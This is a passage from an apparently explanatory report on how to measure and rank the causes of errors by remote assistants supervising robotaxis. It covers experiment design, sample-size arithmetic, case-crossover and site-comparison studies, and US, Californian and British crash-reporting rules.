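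In a later international project, 13 teams of analysts predicted how 14 crews of licensed operators would handle simulated nuclear emergencies at the Halden reactor project's simulator in Norway. The project compared these predictions with what the crews did. The analyst teams' estimates for the same event often differed by a factor of ten or more. In a follow-up with American crews, several analyst teams used the same method and still disagreed, so part of the variation came from the analysts.

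Even these experiments could check only the larger error rates. If none of 14 crews makes a given mistake, the true rate could still be as high as 19 per cent (the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval). Remote assistance should be easier to test, because assistants answer many requests. An analyst could predict how often Waymo's assistants make errors on busy and quiet evenings, and the company could compare the predictions with thousands of the answers it already grades.

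Kirwan's assessors and the Halden teams were also estimating overall error rates for tasks in which several conditions applied at once. An estimate can be accurate because a multiplier that is too high offsets one that is too low. Good results on such tests would therefore only weakly support the ranking of conditions in Williams' table. Outsiders cannot check that ranking directly, because Williams never fully released the data behind his multipliers.

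## How a study could rank the factors

Outsiders could test Williams' ranking without his data if they could count supervisors' errors under known conditions. They would need both experiments and records of ordinary work, and would have to count the same errors in each.

### Defining and grading the errors

Three kinds of error cover most of the supervisors' decisions in the earlier cases.

| Error | Example | Counted as a share of |
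|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Telling a car that a school bus is not loading pupils | Requests answered |
| Missed intervention | Not braking while a remote driver steers towards a fence | Moments when the supervisor should have acted |
| Needless intervention | Stopping a car in a fast lane because of an empty bag | Moments when the supervisor should have left the car alone |

A study must count needless interventions as errors, because otherwise a supervisor who stopped every car at the slightest doubt would have a perfect record. A correct answer can also come too late, so researchers should set a time limit in advance and treat any later answer as a missed intervention.

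A supervisor can miss an intervention only if her job includes watching for when one is needed and she is able to act. Shi and colleagues discuss remote intervention, in which a person overrides the software, for example by ordering a safe stop, but does not advise it or drive the car. If a Waymo car runs a red light without asking for help, the remote assistants have not missed an intervention, though the managers who decided that nobody would watch between requests may have made a mistake.

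Two people would separately watch the recording up to the moment of the decision and grade the error by the worst outcome that could readily have followed: delay, damage, injury or death. They should not know how busy the supervisor was or see what happened next, which would risk hindsight bias. Both would probably grade the wrong answer in Austin as potentially fatal.

Researchers should then rank the factors once for all errors and again for errors that could have killed someone. For example, hurrying might rank first for all errors but lower for potentially fatal ones if it caused hundreds of wrong answers about double-parked vans but hardly any about pedestrians.

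### A control room with four factors

In a simulated control room, researchers could set four conditions at two levels each:

- workload: 40 or 90 requests an hour
- information: every camera view, or one view missing
- authority: a rule stating which of two people must stop the car, or no rule
- time pressure: a bonus for correct answers, or for correct and fast ones.

A factorial experiment tests every combination of the four factors, 16 in this case. Its main advantage over four separate experiments is that it reveals interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. The following error rates are hypothetical.

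| | All camera views | One view missing |
|---|---|---|
| No time pressure | 2% | 3% |
| Time pressure | 3% | 10% |

A researcher who tested time pressure only with a full set of cameras would find that it adds one percentage point to the error rate. Another who tested the missing view only with unhurried people would find the same increase. Adding the two effects predicts an error rate of 4 per cent when both conditions apply, but the true rate is 10 per cent, because assistants who lack a view can usually make up for it by studying the others only if they have time. A company with poor cameras could not learn from either study that rewarding speed is dangerous.

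The authority condition is the hardest to create. A trained actor could play the second person and behave identically every time, so that only the rule changed. But if the danger is that two people each wait for the other, using an actor leaves only one person really deciding whether to wait. Real pairs would be more convincing but would require more participants.

The order of the conditions also matters if each person works under several. Wang and colleagues used a small factorial design to test their vibrating vest, combining three displays with two types of vehicle. They balanced the order of the displays, but scheduling determined whether a participant saw the car or the drone first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference between the vehicles. Hunt and colleagues controlled order more carefully in their first study, arranging the clips so that every possible change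 in the number of drones appeared four times. They found that people rate the same group as harder after a larger one, which is a reason to balance the order and to leave a break between a busy session and a quiet one.

Even a well-run experiment of this kind lasts hours or days, so it cannot reproduce months of reliable service or the fear of losing one's job.

### How many decisions the experiment needs

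Suppose a factor raises the error rate from 2 to 4 per cent. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect (the power) and accept a 5 per cent chance of reporting an effect where none exists (the significance level). The number of independent decisions needed in each condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the chosen significance level and power. With rates of 0.02 and 0.04, n is about 1,140.

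One person's decisions are not independent, because a careless assistant will make several of the errors. If each person makes m decisions and the results of any two correlate at ρ, researchers have to multiply the required number of decisions, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 decisions each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so each condition needs about 3,300 decisions from 165 people. The largest of the six recent experiments on supervising many vehicles had 34 participants in all.

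Asking each person for more decisions does little to reduce the number of people needed. With 100 decisions each, the experiment would still need about 124 people per condition, and no number of decisions would reduce this below 114. Having everyone work under both conditions would help more, because careless people would then affect both error rates equally. If a person's results correlate as strongly between conditions as within them, and working under one condition does not affect performance in the next, about 52 people making 20 decisions under each condition would be enough.

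The factorial design also reduces the number of decisions needed. Half of the decisions are made under time pressure and half without it, and the other three factors are split the same way. With different people in each combination, one experiment with 6,600 decisions can therefore test the average effects of all four factors, whereas four separate experiments would need 26,400. The single experiment could also detect an interaction as large as the one in the table. Detecting an interaction of only two percentage points would take about four times as many decisions.

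These figures assume that people make errors fairly often. If the error rate rose from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent instead, each condition would need about 11,700 independent decisions. Few laboratories could collect so many, but a busy robotaxi company might do so in its normal operations.

### Errors and ordinary minutes in fleet records

A case-crossover study compares the time just before an error with other times when the same person made no error. *Association between Cellular-Telephone Calls and Motor Vehicle Collisions* (Redelmeier and Tibshirani, 1997) used this design to study 699 drivers who had mobile phones and had been in a crash. The researchers used billing records to check whether each driver had been on the phone just before the crash and at a comparable earlier time. They estimated that phone use roughly quadrupled the risk of a collision.

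For remote assistants, researchers could check whether the queue was long, with at least three cars waiting, in the minute before each error and in another minute of the same shift. Suppose they have 200 errors. In 60, the queue was long only in the minute before the error, and in 20 it was long only in the comparison minute. The other 120 don't affect the estimate, because the queue was long in both minutes or in neither. The estimated risk multiplier for a long queue is 60 / 20, or 3.

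The design compares each assistant with herself, so differences between assistants in eyesight, training or temperament cannot explain the result. For the same reason, it cannot measure the effect of anything that stays constant through a shift, such as training or the employer's rules on speed. Fatigue builds up over a shift, so researchers should take comparison minutes from both before and after the error, or from the same hour on another day.

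A busier minute also contains more answers, and so more chances for error. If an assistant gives three answers in one minute and one in another, she is about three times as likely to make an error in the first minute, even if she is equally careful in both. Redelmeier and Tibshirani had a similar problem, because a driver might not have been on the road at the comparison time.

Researchers can avoid this by comparing decisions instead of minutes. They would match each wrong answer with, say, four correct answers to the same type of request in the same city. They could also compare people with different training or shift lengths this way. However, they cannot measure the effect of a factor they match on. If they match every error at 3 am with correct answers at 3 am, they cannot tell whether night shifts affect the risk of error.

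Once researchers have a risk multiplier R, they can calculate the attributable share from the errors alone:

share = (fraction of errors with the factor present) × (R − 1) / R.

The mild factor in the first section's example was present in 75 per cent of errors and doubled the risk, which gives 0.75 × 1/2, or 37.5 per cent, as before. This version suits fleet records because researchers don't have to observe every ordinary hour. But they still need data on correct decisions to estimate R, and a fair sample of the errors. If a company's reviewers look mainly at answers that led to complaints, the sample will contain too few of the errors nobody complained about, so reviewers should also regrade a random selection of answers.

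### Changes in staffing and screens

Differences in company practice are hard to study within one shift, but managers often change staffing or screens at one site before another, which lets a study compare the sites. Suppose a company gives its Arizona assistants a new screen in March and its Michigan assistants the same screen in September. By the summer, the error rate has fallen from 3.0 to 2.0 per cent in Arizona and from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent in Michigan. Michigan's fall of 0.3 percentage points estimates how much Arizona's rate would have fallen without the new screen, because of better software or easier traffic. The other 0.7 points of Arizona's fall are the screen's estimated effect.

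This comparison fails if managers start with the site that has just had its worst month, because an unusually bad month tends to be followed by a better one whatever they do. A company that intends to change every site could draw lots for the order, which would take little extra effort. It should also randomise many teams or shifts instead of two large sites, since the results of any two sites may come to differ by chance.

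If Uber's managers had moved gradually from two people per test car to one and reviewed a random sample of cabin recordings, they could have measured the effect on missed hazards before the Tempe crash.

A new law can create a natural experiment too. Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies to answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Researchers could compare how waiting times changed in California and in states without the law. They should also check whether companies met the deadline by moving people from other queues, where cars would then wait longer.

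### Why adjusting for inattention can hide company practice

Analysts of accident data often adjust for everything they have measured, hoping to isolate each factor. A causal diagram helps them decide which factors not to adjust for. It shows the factors' names, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. For a test car, one arrow might run from crew size to inattention and another from inattention to missed hazards. The table gives hypothetical figures for this diagram.

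| | Two people in the car | One person |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent inattentive | 10% | 30% |
| Hazards missed while attentive | 2% | 2% |
| Hazards missed while inattentive | 20% | 20% |
| Hazards missed overall | 3.8% | 7.4% |

The company's decision to remove the second person nearly doubles the number of missed hazards, entirely by making inattention more common. An analyst who adjusts for inattention removes that effect, because she compares one-person crews only with two-person crews that are equally attentive. She finds no difference and may wrongly conclude that crew size is irrelevant.

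The adjustment can even make the safer practice look worse. Tiredness makes operators inattentive. Suppose it also makes them slow to brake. An operator who stops watching the road despite having a colleague beside her is more likely to be exhausted than one who stops watching when alone. Among inattentive operators, those in two-person crews would then miss more hazards, even though the second person did no harm.

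But the analyst should adjust for route difficulty. A company may send two people on its hardest routes, where hazards are also easier to miss, and a raw comparison would then understate the benefit of the second person. In the diagram, arrows run from route difficulty to both crew size and missed hazards. Inattention comes after the company decides on crew size, so adjusting for it answers the narrower question of whether crew size would still matter if something else, such as a cabin camera, kept attention the same.

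### Whether near-misses predict disasters

Researchers have to count near-misses because disasters are rare. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, companies have reported seven serious-injury crashes and two deaths involving automated vehicles since federal reporting began in 2021. Even if a supervisor's error had contributed to all nine, that would be far too few cases to rank half a dozen factors.

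But near-misses may have different causes from disasters. A tired assistant might give more wrong answers about parked vans but become fully alert when she sees a child. Staging a near-miss adds another problem, because the participant knows no child is there.

Showing that supervisors with more near-misses also have more crashes would not be enough to justify measuring near-misses instead of deaths, because a remedy could reduce near-misses and leave deaths unchanged, or increase them. In medicine, for example, patients with extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the extra beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, two of these drugs suppressed the beats, but patients who took them died at a higher rate than those who took a placebo.

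Companies could test the first link cheaply by comparing assistants' scores in the simulator with their graded errors at work over the following year. If the scores did not predict the errors, the experiment's ranking of factors would be much less credible. Researchers could also check whether the factors rank similarly for errors that could have caused only delay and those that could have killed. If the rankings diverged as potential harm increased, minor errors would be a poor guide to which factors matter most in disastrous ones.

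The strongest test is whether changes that reduce near-misses also reduce injuries. It requires records of many injuries, because a fall from ten a year to five could easily be chance, whereas a fall from 100 to 50 almost certainly could not. Companies would probably have to pool several years of records, and until they do, the link between near-misses and disasters will be an assumption. That assumption is safest for errors like the wrong answer in Austin, which would have led to a death if a child had been in the road.

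### What American companies must report

In the US, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a company to report a crash within five days if its automated system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist being hit, or set off an airbag. For driverless cars, the five-day rule also covers crashes that require a tow, and companies must report many minor crashes monthly. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* criticised the 2025 version for dropping the towing criterion for driver-assistance systems.

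The 30-second rule may not cover some remote-driving crashes. If a remote driver has had full control for a minute before hitting something, the automated system was not engaged in the last 30 seconds, so the company might not have to report the crash under the order's wording.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. The narrative is where a company would naturally explain what a remote assistant told the car, so the public may not see one of the most useful parts of the report for this research.

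The order currently runs until April 2028. NHTSA received 14 comments on its 2026 request to continue collecting the reports, and although several comments proposed changes, it decided to keep the order in its current form, according to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. It expects about 5,400 driverless-vehicle crashes and 3,700 initial reports of driver-assistance crashes a year. NHTSA is also preparing voluntary guidance that is likely to cover remote operations, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026).

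California goes further in some respects. Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, companies must report crashes, miles driven and "immobilisations", which are stops in a traffic lane that end only when somebody retrieves the car or drives it, in person or remotely. For each immobilisation, companies must state how long it lasted, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of their cars stopped at once. Companies with testing permits must also report hard braking on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. These reports could help researchers find near-misses, though a car may brake hard for a good reason.

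The definition of an immobilisation leaves out most waits for a remote assistant. It would have covered only a small fraction of Waymo's long stops during the San Francisco power cut, because the cars usually drove on by themselves eventually. California has also ended its disengagement reports. Companies must still report when a test driver takes over after a system failure, but the records may no longer include cases where a driver takes over because working software has misjudged a cyclist.

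The state now also regulates remote staff. Remote drivers and assistants need a driving licence, which may be foreign, and must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop. Remote drivers of heavy vehicles can drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but the rules set no such limit for remote drivers of cars.

| Record a study would need | Federal order | California rules |
|---|---|---|
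| Crashes | Yes | Yes |
| Miles driven | No | Yes |
| Long stops | No | Only if somebody had to retrieve or drive the car |
| Takeovers by test drivers | No | Only after a system failure |
| Remote assistants' answers and waiting times | No | No |
| Hours on shift and length of the queue | No | No |

Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that California's Department of Motor Vehicles can demand more information about traffic violations or risky behaviour. The department could presumably ask about a wrong answer like the one in Austin. But it would be asking because somebody had noticed a problem, so the answers would not show how often assistants are right.

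### Britain's investigators and the missing records

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates inspectors who will investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles in order to reduce future risks, without establishing blame or liability. The NTSB works on a similar principle in the United States. A remote assistant may speak more freely to such an investigator than to the police, although her employer could still dismiss her for what she admits. The Act also makes it a crime for the companies it regulates to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information in certain circumstances.

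Much of this depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said it aimed to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027 and to allow small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. The inspectors should eventually produce better accounts of individual incidents, but researchers will still need records of ordinary work to compare with those accounts.

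In the United States, the companies hold most of those records and publish few of them. The unpublished figures include how often vehicles request help, how long they wait for an answer and how often the answer is wrong. The companies' concern about rivals is reasonable for software details and perhaps for request rates, which could reveal how capable a system is. That concern is a weaker reason to withhold the records from a regulator or an independent research body that would publish only combined results.

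A small disclosure could be enough. Each company could supply a random sample of 10,000 requests a year, with the question, the answer and its grade, the waiting time, the length of the queue and the assistant's hours on shift. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the sample would contain about 200 errors, as many as in the case-crossover example. At 0.2 per cent, it would contain only about 20, and the companies would need to pool their samples or supply larger ones.
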